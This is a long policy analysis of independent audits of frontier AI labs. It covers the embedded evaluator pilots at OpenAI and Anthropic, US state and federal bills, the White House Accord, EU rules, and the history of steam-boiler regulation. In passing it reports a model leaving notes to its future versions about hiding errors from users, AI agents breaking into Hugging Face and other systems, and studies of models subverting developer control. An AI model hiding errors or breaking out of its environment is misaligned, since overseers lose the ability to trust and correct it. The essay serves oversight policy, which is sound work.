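Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides its task into four questions: whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Auditors have reason to look during training as well as afterwards, because OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave notes during training advising its future versions to hide errors from users,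 according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo's staff will see relevant code, training data and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it isn't technically feasible, but not merely because the information makes the company look bad. The same rules apply to redactions in the two reports. Apollo may tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions.

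The rules on talking to staff are tighter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These rules guard against publishing a rumour as fact, but they make it hard for a worried employee to speak without the employer knowing. The House committee learned about the pressure on Boeing's engineers partly from a survey of the engineers themselves.

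Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms unusually openly. Transluce's staff may use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and pays for computing, but pays neither Transluce nor its staff for the work. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

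Transluce controls the text of its report, except that OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information and it may not publish results about internal-only models. Only the safety committee will get the complete version. The results about internal-only models would be the most useful part for outsiders, since the Hugging Face attack began with agents inside OpenAI, and a problem found before release gives the public more time to react. Transluce also writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

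Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all of whom had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face review, argued that the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to.

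OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Nobody has settled how much an embedded assessor should see, but evaluators have set some minimum conditions in a voluntary standard called AEF-1. Transluce will use it to report the terms it worked under.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Auditors are best at checking that kind of claim. The assessors will instead study whether safeguards and tests work well and whether models misbehave, questions that even excellent researchers can answer only partially. OpenAI may well learn more from their work than from an audit of its commitments, but outsiders won't learn from these reports whether the company kept those commitments,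 except by accident. Goodfire's project is even less like an audit, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models.

### Anthropic's terms, and the first report

Anthropic offered METR considerably more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company can't publish all of its safety evidence, because some would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, broadly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, whereas OpenAI gave Apollo a list of approved people.

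UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and don't need permission. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. It could publish without approval, and Anthropic could ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture.

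On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up AI research at the company. The redaction terms were much broader than the October announcement suggested, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR was free to share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

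That reason is plausible because a detailed account of how one company uses AI to build better AI would be valuable to its rivals, some of which might be less careful. METR was also allowed to disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood had given the company a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they had no right to disclose the redactions.

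METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it. A second evaluator with the same access might therefore have reached a different conclusion. Readers can't tell how likely that is, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence they would need.

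## What current laws and pledges require of AI audits

Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access. No American law yet requires a frontier developer to admit an auditor. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will be the first to do so, requiring yearly audits from 2028. Most other plans for regular audits are pledges that companies can drop or proposals that no legislature has passed.

| Instrument | Status | Criteria | Interval | Who checks | Consequence |
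|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | The company's own safety framework, plus duties to publish and not to mislead | Yearly from 2028 | A competent outsider with no financial interest in the company, which chooses and pays | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Laws | Companies must publish a safety framework and follow it | No audit required | State officials | Fines |
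| White House Accord | Pledge | Whether the company's controls work "as intended" | Not specified | An independent auditor or evaluator whom the company chooses | None in law |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk" | Ongoing assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size | An independent organisation | The auditor must find the safety protocols rigorous enough |
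| Senator Cantwell's framework | Proposal | Standards written by NIST, the federal standards agency | Before release, with continuous testing | Independent auditors and government testers | Developers must meet the standards before release |
| American AI Security Act | Bill in Congress | Federal regulations and the judgement of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Before release and after substantial changes | The NSA | Developers must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before release |
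| California's expert panel | Recommendations | Baseline standards set by the state | Throughout training, development and use | Licensed auditors, whom the state might assign | Auditors can lose their licence; the state can shut down a dangerous model |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Law and voluntary code | General legal duties, which the code spells out | New models, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators whom the company chooses | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

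Public bodies would write the audit criteria under Cantwell's framework, the American AI Security Act and the California panel's plan, but none of these is law.

### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets that definition, whichever is later.

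The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the text the first chamber passed, requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from models it uses only internally. An auditor who worked through that list would at least have to ask about systems the public never sees.

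The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties, describe any material deviation, and recommend improvements. She must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have real power. Her report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain her methods and the kind of information she reviewed.

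The auditor doesn't have to say whether the company's thresholds are low enough. The company must describe its thresholds but may set them where it likes, so Lax, with its limit of 15 successful trial cyberattacks out of 20, could pass every year. Illinois can fine a developer for departing from its own framework, so Strict would have broken the law when its staff began using a model two days before its tests ended. Strict's fine might be tiny, since the amount depends on how serious the breach is, but Lax would not risk a fine at all.

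Two other provisions discourage weak promises. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so Strict could still delete its promise about staff but would have to defend the deletion publicly. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule gives the auditor a criterion that the company didn't write. If Lax announced that its model posed no serious cyber risk, she could compare the announcement with the log of 14 successful attacks.

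The law also requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". These standards cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and report the results, but they don't define how much help with a biological weapon is too much for an AI system to give.

To be eligible, an auditor must have shown competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The rules do not create a register of auditors like the one California is creating under AB 1405, or limit how many years an auditor may serve the same client. The developer can replace an auditor it finds too strict.

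The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require her to work on its premises and forbid her to take notes or to copy or keep documents. These limits protect valuable secrets. They would also make it hard to check her work later the way the PCAOB checks accountants' work, because inspectors judge an audit by its files.

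The engrossed text protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a danger or a violation to state officials, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but it doesn't list the auditor. An engineer who knew that a record was missing would therefore have clearer protection if he told the attorney general than if he told the auditor.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose redactions after their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring.

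The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. Each later violation can cost up to $3 million. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. An unfavourable audit report isn't itself a violation, but it may document one. A developer therefore pays for evidence that the state could use against it, which gives it another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

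### California and New York: frameworks without audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires an audit. Illinois is the only one of the three states that does, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause. The final law requires developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but doesn't require them to use any.

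*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The hope is that this will produce evidence for better rules later. To check the claims, California relies on its own officials, whistleblowers and any outside reviews companies choose to commission.

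The Illinois audits may help with that. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. A developer will probably write one framework for all three states, so an auditor hired to satisfy Illinois would in effect check the framework that California and New York officials rely on. Those officials could then read the auditor's published report.

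### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of checks:

- The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
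- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The words "as intended" determine what the auditor can conclude. If a company intends its monitor to catch at least 60% of its AI agents' attempts to reach outside networks, and the auditor finds that it catches 63%, the control is operating as intended even though it misses more than a third of attempts. A company that intends to catch 99% but catches 97% could get a worse report. The accord does not set a target or require companies to have one.

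The board committee is a sensible addition because it lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers whose work she examined. But as the National Law Review notes, the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious finding. It also has no rules on the auditor's qualifications or independence, and companies don't have to publish the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Instead, the companies are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

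The accord had no dates until 3 December, when Trump's AI task force met the companies. The White House statement, as CNA reported it, contains these milestones:

| By | Each company should |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and have a board committee meet to review its compliance |

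The companies set the standards themselves. According to the White House, the signatories committed to having "minimum internal standards" in place, but the statement doesn't specify whether they will share one set or write six. One shared set would at least hold Strict and Lax to the same minimum. If each company writes its own, they would meet the January deadline with more documents like the safety frameworks most of them already have.

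The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", a term nobody has fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on reporting by the American news site Semafor. An auditor hired in December therefore can't yet know the full scope of the job. The board committees should review compliance by the same day in January that the standards are due, so a committee that meets on time may have to work with standards that are only a few days old or not yet issued.

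Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the schedule has no date for finishing an audit. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, agree on a narrow scope in the spring, receive a confidential report in the autumn and still keep every dated promise. It would face no penalty for breaking one. However, the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

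### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would codify some of these steps. Its sponsors, who include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would apply to companies that invest heavily in AI research, vary their duties by developer size, and replace differing state rules with uniform national ones.

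The FRONTIER Act's audit would go further than the one in Illinois, where an auditor can pass Lax for keeping its promises without judging whether they are good enough. Under the Act, an independent organisation would have to find that a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to meet a test of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk", according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

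An auditor needs to know what level of risk counts as "acceptable." Illinois defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. If six large developers each independently have a probability *p* of causing such a catastrophe in any year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^60. That chance is about 6% if *p* is 0.1% and about 45% if *p* is 1%. Two honest auditors could each call one of these yearly risks small, even though one would be accepting nearly eight times as much risk over the decade.

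If Congress or a regulator set a numerical limit on risk, auditors would agree on the target but couldn't measure whether a company had met it. No test available today can distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. Auditors would probably check instead whether the company had taken the precautions that other developers consider normal. Some might refuse to give an opinion, as accounting firms did on the design of platforms' algorithms in Europe.

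Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that relies on federal standards. According to MeriTalk, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would first develop standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. The standards would cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape from secure test environments. Independent auditors would then verify that a developer meets the federal safeguards before it releases a model, and government and independent experts would keep testing.

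Her plan is the closest to how aviation works, but also the slowest to set up. NIST published its general framework for managing AI risk in January 2023, about two years after Congress asked for it. The framework is voluntary and consists mostly of guidance on how organisations should manage risk, which is easier to write than a limit on what a model may do. If the new standards took as long, several generations of models would appear before auditors had standards to use. NIST could shorten the wait by starting with rules on conduct, such as how to isolate a model during a hacking test.

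The American AI Security Act would rely on government testers instead of auditors. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information on its training and safety tests, before its first release and after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, and could get 30 more, to look for abilities that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

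The NSA review has force because a company that fails it can't sell the product. The NSA also has secret intelligence about attackers that no private auditor could see. But if the government doesn't finish in time, the developer may release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would let some models through by default. If six developers each submitted a model every two months, the NSA would receive 36 a year, and with 60-day reviews it would have about six under review at any time. The bill covers models intended for release, so a model used only inside a company might escape review. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have escaped it if OpenAI never meant to release them.

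Gottheimer's bill would replace a voluntary arrangement under an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government was keeping its criteria private. Without access to those criteria, outsiders can't judge what a favourable review means.

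Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, and any bill still pending lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override a veto. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only less strict state laws and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

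The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315 would let a developer comply with a federal regime instead of the state's if officials have found it equivalent. One condition is that the federal rules require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. A federal law that replaced state rules outright could override that condition. If the federal audits were weak, developers could then face less scrutiny than Illinois now plans.

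### What California's experts recommended

On 18 November, Governor Newsom published recommendations from four experts he had appointed in September: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to Random Lengths News, they want the state to set binding baseline standards for every AI company, and independent organisations to test and verify the companies' systems during training, development and use. Auditors would check companies against the state's requirements, so a company could no longer make its audit easier by promising less.

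The panel's other proposals deal with weaknesses in the laws California passed in September. The panel would turn SB 813's voluntary credential for auditors into a licence, which the state could revoke if an auditor lost its independence or technical competence. According to CalMatters, it also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, much as Gujarat's pollution board did. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for a public computing service. That would make audits slightly more expensive, which might deter companies from voluntary audits but not from compulsory ones.

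The panel would let state officials order a developer of large systems to shut down a dangerous model it refused to contain, a much stronger sanction than a fine. These developers would have to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency. An auditor could test part of this in advance by asking the company to shut down a copy and timing how long it takes. Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the state could limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

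The panel hasn't written the standards. It recommends that the state draw on national and international standards, but those mostly cover how companies manage risk, so officials would still need to set limits for the models themselves. Rules on shutdown and incident reports are much easier to make specific, since anyone can check whether a report arrived within 48 hours. These rules may also come first, because Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. The statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention standards or audits.

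Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature has told a commission to study how to license AI auditors and to recommend a law, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such laws.

### The European Union

The EU already imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required them to document how they built a model and to publish a summary of the training data. If the training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

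These duties are binding but not very specific, and none requires a developer to hire an outside auditor. The EU has a precedent for such a requirement, since its law on online platforms mandates a yearly audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the Californian and New York laws as rules that mainly make developers assess and disclose their risks. That grouping understates one difference, because the European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it itself, or appoint independent experts to do so.

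A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out the duties. Developers that sign it can use it to show compliance until official standards exist, while others have to convince the Commission another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for an evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. Because so few organisations can examine a frontier model, the second exception could apply fairly often. When the outside test does take place, the evaluator tests the model but doesn't have to check,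 as an auditor in Illinois would, whether the company kept its other commitments under the code.

The EU's fines are much heavier than the American ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

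The AI Act also covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The EU planned to have technical standards ready before the requirements for these systems took effect. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to turn such terms into requirements that companies could test. They missed their original deadline of April 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, largely because companies would otherwise have to comply without knowing what compliance meant.

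An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for most of these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The missing standards were one reason for the delay. Several governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and businesses had lobbied for lighter ones. Companies could have complied without the standards, which are optional, but they would have had to work out for themselves how to prove compliance.

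The EU waited for official standards in one part of the law, but the duties on general-purpose models went ahead on time without them. Those duties are general, and the EU supplemented them with a voluntary Code of Practice. The code took less than a year to write, which was quicker than developing standards, but it leaves more for each developer to decide.

The Act links audits to standards for one group of high-risk systems, those that identify people by features such as their faces. A maker that fully applies an official standard may assess its own system. If no standard exists, or the maker follows only part of it, a notified body has to do the assessment. EU legislators thus treated an outside assessor as a substitute for a missing standard. Without a standard, the assessor would have to decide for itself how often a system may mistake one person for another and still have "appropriate"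 accuracy.

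## The arguments for and against auditing before standards exist

Many supporters of AI audits share the view behind the European rule on identification systems that an outside assessor is better than nothing when a standard is missing. Some of them want audits to come before standards because the findings would show what a standard should require. Critics expect such audits to produce comforting reports and delay the rules that matter.

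### The case for auditing now

In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can yet write sound technical standards for frontier AI.
2. Audits against companies' own claims still produce reliable information.
3. Buyers, insurers, courts and legislators act on that information, and companies behave better as a result.
4. Audits teach regulators what to require.

Governments should therefore start regular audits now and write the standards later.

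The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, comes closest to holding all of these views. It likes the companies' pledge to the White House because the companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes and can choose an auditor without a government licence. Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and their co-writers put most weight on learning in *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026. They argue that a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits leaves people exposed. They present California's SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, but not as a final solution.

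The best-known academic version is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic. Under their plan, a government would license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The regulator could write detailed rules, watch for breaches and fine offenders. But the government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and could revoke the licence of a regulator that failed to achieve them. An early draft, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), gives this government control as a key difference from self-regulation.

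Andrew Freedman's non-profit Fathom promotes a similar plan built on independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* would make verification compulsory where a catastrophe is possible and voluntary for other harms to people and property.

| Proposal | Who decides what is safe enough | Who checks | Must companies take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The government | Licensed private regulators | Yes |
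| Independent verification organisations | The government | Licensed verifiers | Yes for catastrophic risks, no for other harms |
| "Trust but verify" | Each company, for now | Government bodies, with outside evaluators | Yes, large developers must publish a framework and follow it |
| The White House pledge | Each company | Any outside auditor the company chooses | No |

Two of the four proposals would not let companies choose the criteria. Fathom objects to a plan OpenAI published in June 2026 because a federal body would set only the audit method. Fathom wants that body to define "safe enough" as well.

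An outcome set by the government can still be very vague. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest that a private regulator's tests should justify "high confidence" that attackers can't get useful help from a model. A group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise its view as it saw more tests. The requirement would be binding but not specific, and any technical standard would come from the experts' decisions.

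### Whether anyone can write the standards

Many researchers agree that the science isn't ready. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. She adds that results become less certain when several systems act together. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from Fathom's side, also concedes that "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs".

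China has already written technical standards for AI with numerical thresholds. Hadfield and Clark describe one for services such as chatbots. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and at most 5% of the acceptable ones.

It is less clear that the standard is sound. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden requests answers one in 20. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 14 versions of a request would have about a 51% chance of getting an answer. That may be tolerable for requests for offensive jokes but not for requests about nerve gas. Hadfield and Clark write that the effect of these rules on the quality and cost of Chinese systems is still unknown.

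They also argue that setting the missing standards is partly a political problem, not just a scientific one. Everyone agreed that riverboat boilers shouldn't explode, so a government could leave the details to engineers. People disagree about how much unfairness or danger to accept from AI in return for faster innovation. Auditors can't find the right answer by examining more companies, so someone accountable to voters has to choose.

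The premise therefore holds for limits on a model's dangerous abilities, but not for rules on company conduct. The lack of such limits gives a government a reason to start audits, but it does not justify relying on companies' promises about their conduct.

### What an audit of promises reveals

A company's records can contain evidence of problems for months before anyone reads them. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic found its models' break-ins only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. An outsider assigned to read those records could have found the break-ins earlier, without any theory of how dangerous a model may be.

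Freedman and Hadfield also claim that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents. That claim is too strong for the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. It seems fair for the Anthropic case, which went undetected at the time.

Some of the strongest supporters of audits think it isn't enough to check whether developers keep their promises. Fathom writes that verifiers should run their own tests on the models, and compares this to crash-testing a car instead of auditing the manufacturer's paperwork. Crash tests are useful because engineers know how the results relate to real crashes, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about AI models outside the test settings.

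An audit of promises thus answers a narrow question fairly reliably, and the premise is true only of that question.

### Who acts on the findings

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs an institute that campaigns for audits, thinks the market could enforce them without a mandate. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he suggests that large companies might demand an audit before relying on a model, and insurers before writing a policy. One of his institute's funders, the AI Underwriting Company, would presumably benefit from this.

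Buyers of AI may not push very hard for thorough checks. In the July 2026 article *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl observes that someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because he doesn't want it to burn down. With AI, much of the possible harm would fall on other people, so some buyers might see a lightly checked product as one whose maker had concentrated on useful features. A bank, for example, has good reason to check that a model won't leak its customers' data, but much less reason to pay for a check on whether it helps strangers build weapons.

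Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers can't price AI risks until the law is clear about who is liable. Insurers also need audit findings that distinguish low-risk developers from high-risk ones. Suppose a catastrophe would lead to a claim of $1 billion. Before the insurer's own costs, a fair yearly premium is $1 million for a developer with a 0.1% yearly risk and $10 million for one with a 1% risk. If no auditor can tell the two developers apart, the insurer has to charge them about the same, so the careful one isn't rewarded with a lower premium.

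Insurers might also exclude AI from their policies altogether, in which case they would have no reason to ask for audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' pending requests for such exclusions.

The Cato Institute relies more on courts. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company for breaking a public pledge. After an accident, a court could use the audit record to distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake. Courts might eventually treat the pledge as industry custom and apply it even to companies that never signed it. But Cato also raises two questions that nobody has answered: who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution.

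Supporters of audits disagree about what should follow a bad report. According to Fathom's description of the June 2026 plans, a draft federal bill would let state and federal attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or deter the model's release, and OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. Ohio legislators have proposed a reward for developers that submit to verification, much like the presumption of reasonable care that California dropped from SB 813.

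Private pressure will probably make AI more reliable for the people who pay for it. But a catastrophe would mostly harm people who are neither customers nor policyholders, so an audit finding about catastrophic risk may change little unless a legislature sets the consequences.

### Steam boilers, from inspection to law

Steam boilers are a long-running test case for the claim that audits teach regulators what to require. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, there were thousands of boiler explosions in the United States and Europe in the 19th century. Inspectors examined many of the boilers in use for decades, and binding rules eventually followed.

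Engineers understood much of the danger of boiler explosions early. Hadfield and Clark cite safety standards that the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, developed in 1836 for the design, materials and maintenance of boilers. They write that these standards ultimately addressed the problem, which simplifies the history. Congress left most of the institute's advice out of its first steamboat safety law, in 1838. The law required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months and to pay the inspector, who gave his opinion on whether the boiler was sound and fit for use. It set no pressure limit and prescribed no test.

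Congress passed a stricter steamboat law in 1852, after boilers kept exploding under an earlier one. The new law required inspectors to test the boilers of passenger steamboats with water at one and a half times the highest working pressure, and it required engineers to have a licence. The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that it greatly reduced deaths from explosions. Both laws required owners to have their boats inspected, so the comparison suggests that specific criteria mattered, although Congress also reorganised the inspectors in 1852.

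These laws didn't cover factories. In 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling factory owners insurance that came with regular inspections. Hartford had to pay if an insured boiler blew up, so it had good reason to inspect carefully. Most of the damage from an explosion fell on the factory and its workers, so owners had more reason to buy this insurance than AI developers have to insure against harm to strangers. Hartford also published lists of explosions in its magazine, so other engineers could learn from them.

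Insured boilers were probably safer than others, partly because careful owners were more likely to buy insurance. But owners who didn't want an inspector could go without insurance. More than 2,000 American boilers exploded in the 1880s, when the insurer Hartford had been in business for over a decade. By the early 1900s there were about 400 explosions a year, roughly double the yearly average in the 1880s, though the country also had far more boilers.

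In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Engineers blamed a crack in a seam where two steel plates overlapped. The overlap hid such cracks, so even a diligent inspector could miss them. Design World describes a public outcry, and another boiler exploded in the state the next year. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a five-person Board of Boiler Rules then drafted a brief set of rules, which the legislature endorsed. The rules limited steam pressure (to 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers) and gave guidelines for parts such as rivets. They became law in 1908. Boiler insurers held one of the board's seats, so they could bring what their inspectors had learned directly into the rules.

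ASME published its first national code in 1914. Some boilermakers opposed its pressure limits, and several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements. Others argued that the government had no business interfering with private companies. The code required larger boiler drums to have seams in which the plates met edge to edge under covering straps. This ruled out the kind of seam that had failed at Brockton, so inspectors no longer had to check new drums of that size for the hidden cracks that formed in it.

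Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even though steam pressures rose. Better steel and welding also helped, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the code. Some states took a very long time to pass their own boiler laws. About a century after Brockton, the National Board, an association of boiler inspectors, published an article on why South Carolina's new law had taken so long.

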